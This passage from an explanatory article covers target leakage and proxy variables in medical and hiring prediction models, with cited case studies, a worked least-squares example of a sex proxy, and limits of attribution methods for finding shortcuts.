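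Ramadan and colleagues knew about the leak in advance, whereas researchers in an earlier case suspected one because of the model's explanations. *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017) describes a model that initially used medications to predict whether a hospital would admit a patient. After the researchers added diagnoses, its accuracy rose sharply, and diagnoses replaced medications in the explanations. They realised that doctors decide on admission at the time of the final diagnosis, so the model was mostly looking up the admission rate for each diagnosis.

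Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, points out that the model's inputs included drugs for high blood pressure. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) adds that the model's most influential inputs depended on decisions by people who already knew the diagnosis.

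A high attribution score is only a reason to check when and why somebody recorded the value, because strong risk factors also get high scores. A leak can also be hard to spot from the input's name. *Don't Push the Button!* notes that the patient's ID number helped to predict cancer in one competition dataset.

### Why removing one leak may not be enough

Several inputs often record the same clinical suspicion. Suppose that antibiotics, blood cultures and lactate tests are noisy copies of it, each with a noise variance of 0.2, and that the label equals the suspicion. If an engineer deletes antibiotics and refits the model by least squares, the weights on the other two inputs rise from 0.31 to 0.45. The error increases only from 0.0625 to 0.091, because the refitted model uses those two inputs in place of antibiotics.

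*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a review of 19 studies, notes that haemoglobin and blood urea can rank highly in importance even though they mainly reflect the kidney damage that creatinine already measures. Doctors diagnose the disease partly from creatinine. If it were removed from the inputs, the model would still have these substitutes, and their importance could be mistaken for a discovery about risk factors.

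Removing related inputs in stages gives a better idea of how much accuracy depends on leakage. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) describes ten kinds of model trained to identify past heart attacks among 442,067 survey respondents. All had AUCs of about 0.89. Removing two inputs that often follow a heart attack, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, lowered each model's AUC by about 0.05. Removing past strokes as well lowered it by another 0.008. Strokes may also be a genuine sign of risk, so it is less clear that a screening model should exclude them.

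### Proxies for protected attributes

In credit and hiring, a company may remove a protected attribute such as sex and still have a model that reproduces its effect. Suppose past hiring scores were $y = q + a$, where $q$ is an applicant's qualification and $a$ is 1 for men and −1 for women. Equally qualified women therefore scored 2 points lower. Let half of the applicants be women, and let $z$, perhaps based on career breaks, have variance 1, a correlation of 0.9 with $a$ and no relation to $q$. If the company excludes $a$, least squares gives

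$$f = q + 0.9z.$$

The average of $z$ is 0.9 for men and −0.9 for women, so women now score 1.62 points lower on average than equally qualified men, which is 81% of the original gap. If the column for sex stays in the table with a weight of zero, its gradient, marginal Shapley value and permutation importance are zero, and changing the recorded sex on an application does not change the score.

An auditor should therefore compare the model's outputs, and the decisions based on them, for men and women with the same qualifications. This requires data on sex, even if the model never receives it, and a measure of qualification that is not itself biased. Attribution can then help to explain any gap. For each input, the auditor subtracts the average marginal Shapley value among women from the average among men. Here the difference is 1.62 for $z$ and zero for $a$, so the gap comes from $z$. Somebody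 still has to judge whether $z$ is a legitimate requirement for the job. Conditional Shapley values would give sex some credit, but they would not show which input carries its effect.

A non-zero attribution score for sex doesn't prove that a model disadvantages women. The model $f = q + 0.9z - 0.81a$ uses sex ($a$) directly, but the $-0.81a$ term cancels the average effect of $z$, so equally qualified men and women get the same output on average.

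An additive model with one threshold for everyone detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. Over repeated runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues deleted every term that used sex, the gap fell by about two thirds, to 4.3 points, yet they conclude that proxies for sex account for most of the gap. They didn't refit the model after the deletion, and a refitted model might have used other inputs to recover some of the effect of sex. Setting separate thresholds for women and men reduced the gap to 1.3 points.

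Closing one gap between men and women can widen another. With separate thresholds, the difference in the share of alarms that were correct grew from 3.8 to 7.0 percentage points. Auditors therefore have to state which kind of error matters for the decision, and they have to repeat the audit whenever the model is retrained.

### What published cases leave unknown

Published cases do not show how common shortcuts are, because researchers tend to investigate models they already suspect, and a hospital that finds nothing wrong has little reason to publish. Ramadan and colleagues provide one of the few figures with a clear denominator. Among 92 frequently cited studies that predicted events during a hospital stay, 37 used diagnostic codes from the same stay. But all of these studies used versions of one research database, and the count does not show how much each model relied on the codes or whether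 any hospital used the models.

The cases also can't show how often attribution misses a shortcut, because shortcuts that nobody finds go unreported. Even the famous examples provide little evidence about the miss rate. Zech and colleagues published no heatmaps of the pneumonia network itself, and Badgeley and colleagues based their conclusion on matching. DeGrave and colleagues looked at attribution maps when they already knew from the loss of accuracy that something was wrong. To estimate the miss rate, researchers would have to record what they conclude from attribution about a representative sample of deployed models before testing each model with matched patients or edited inputs.
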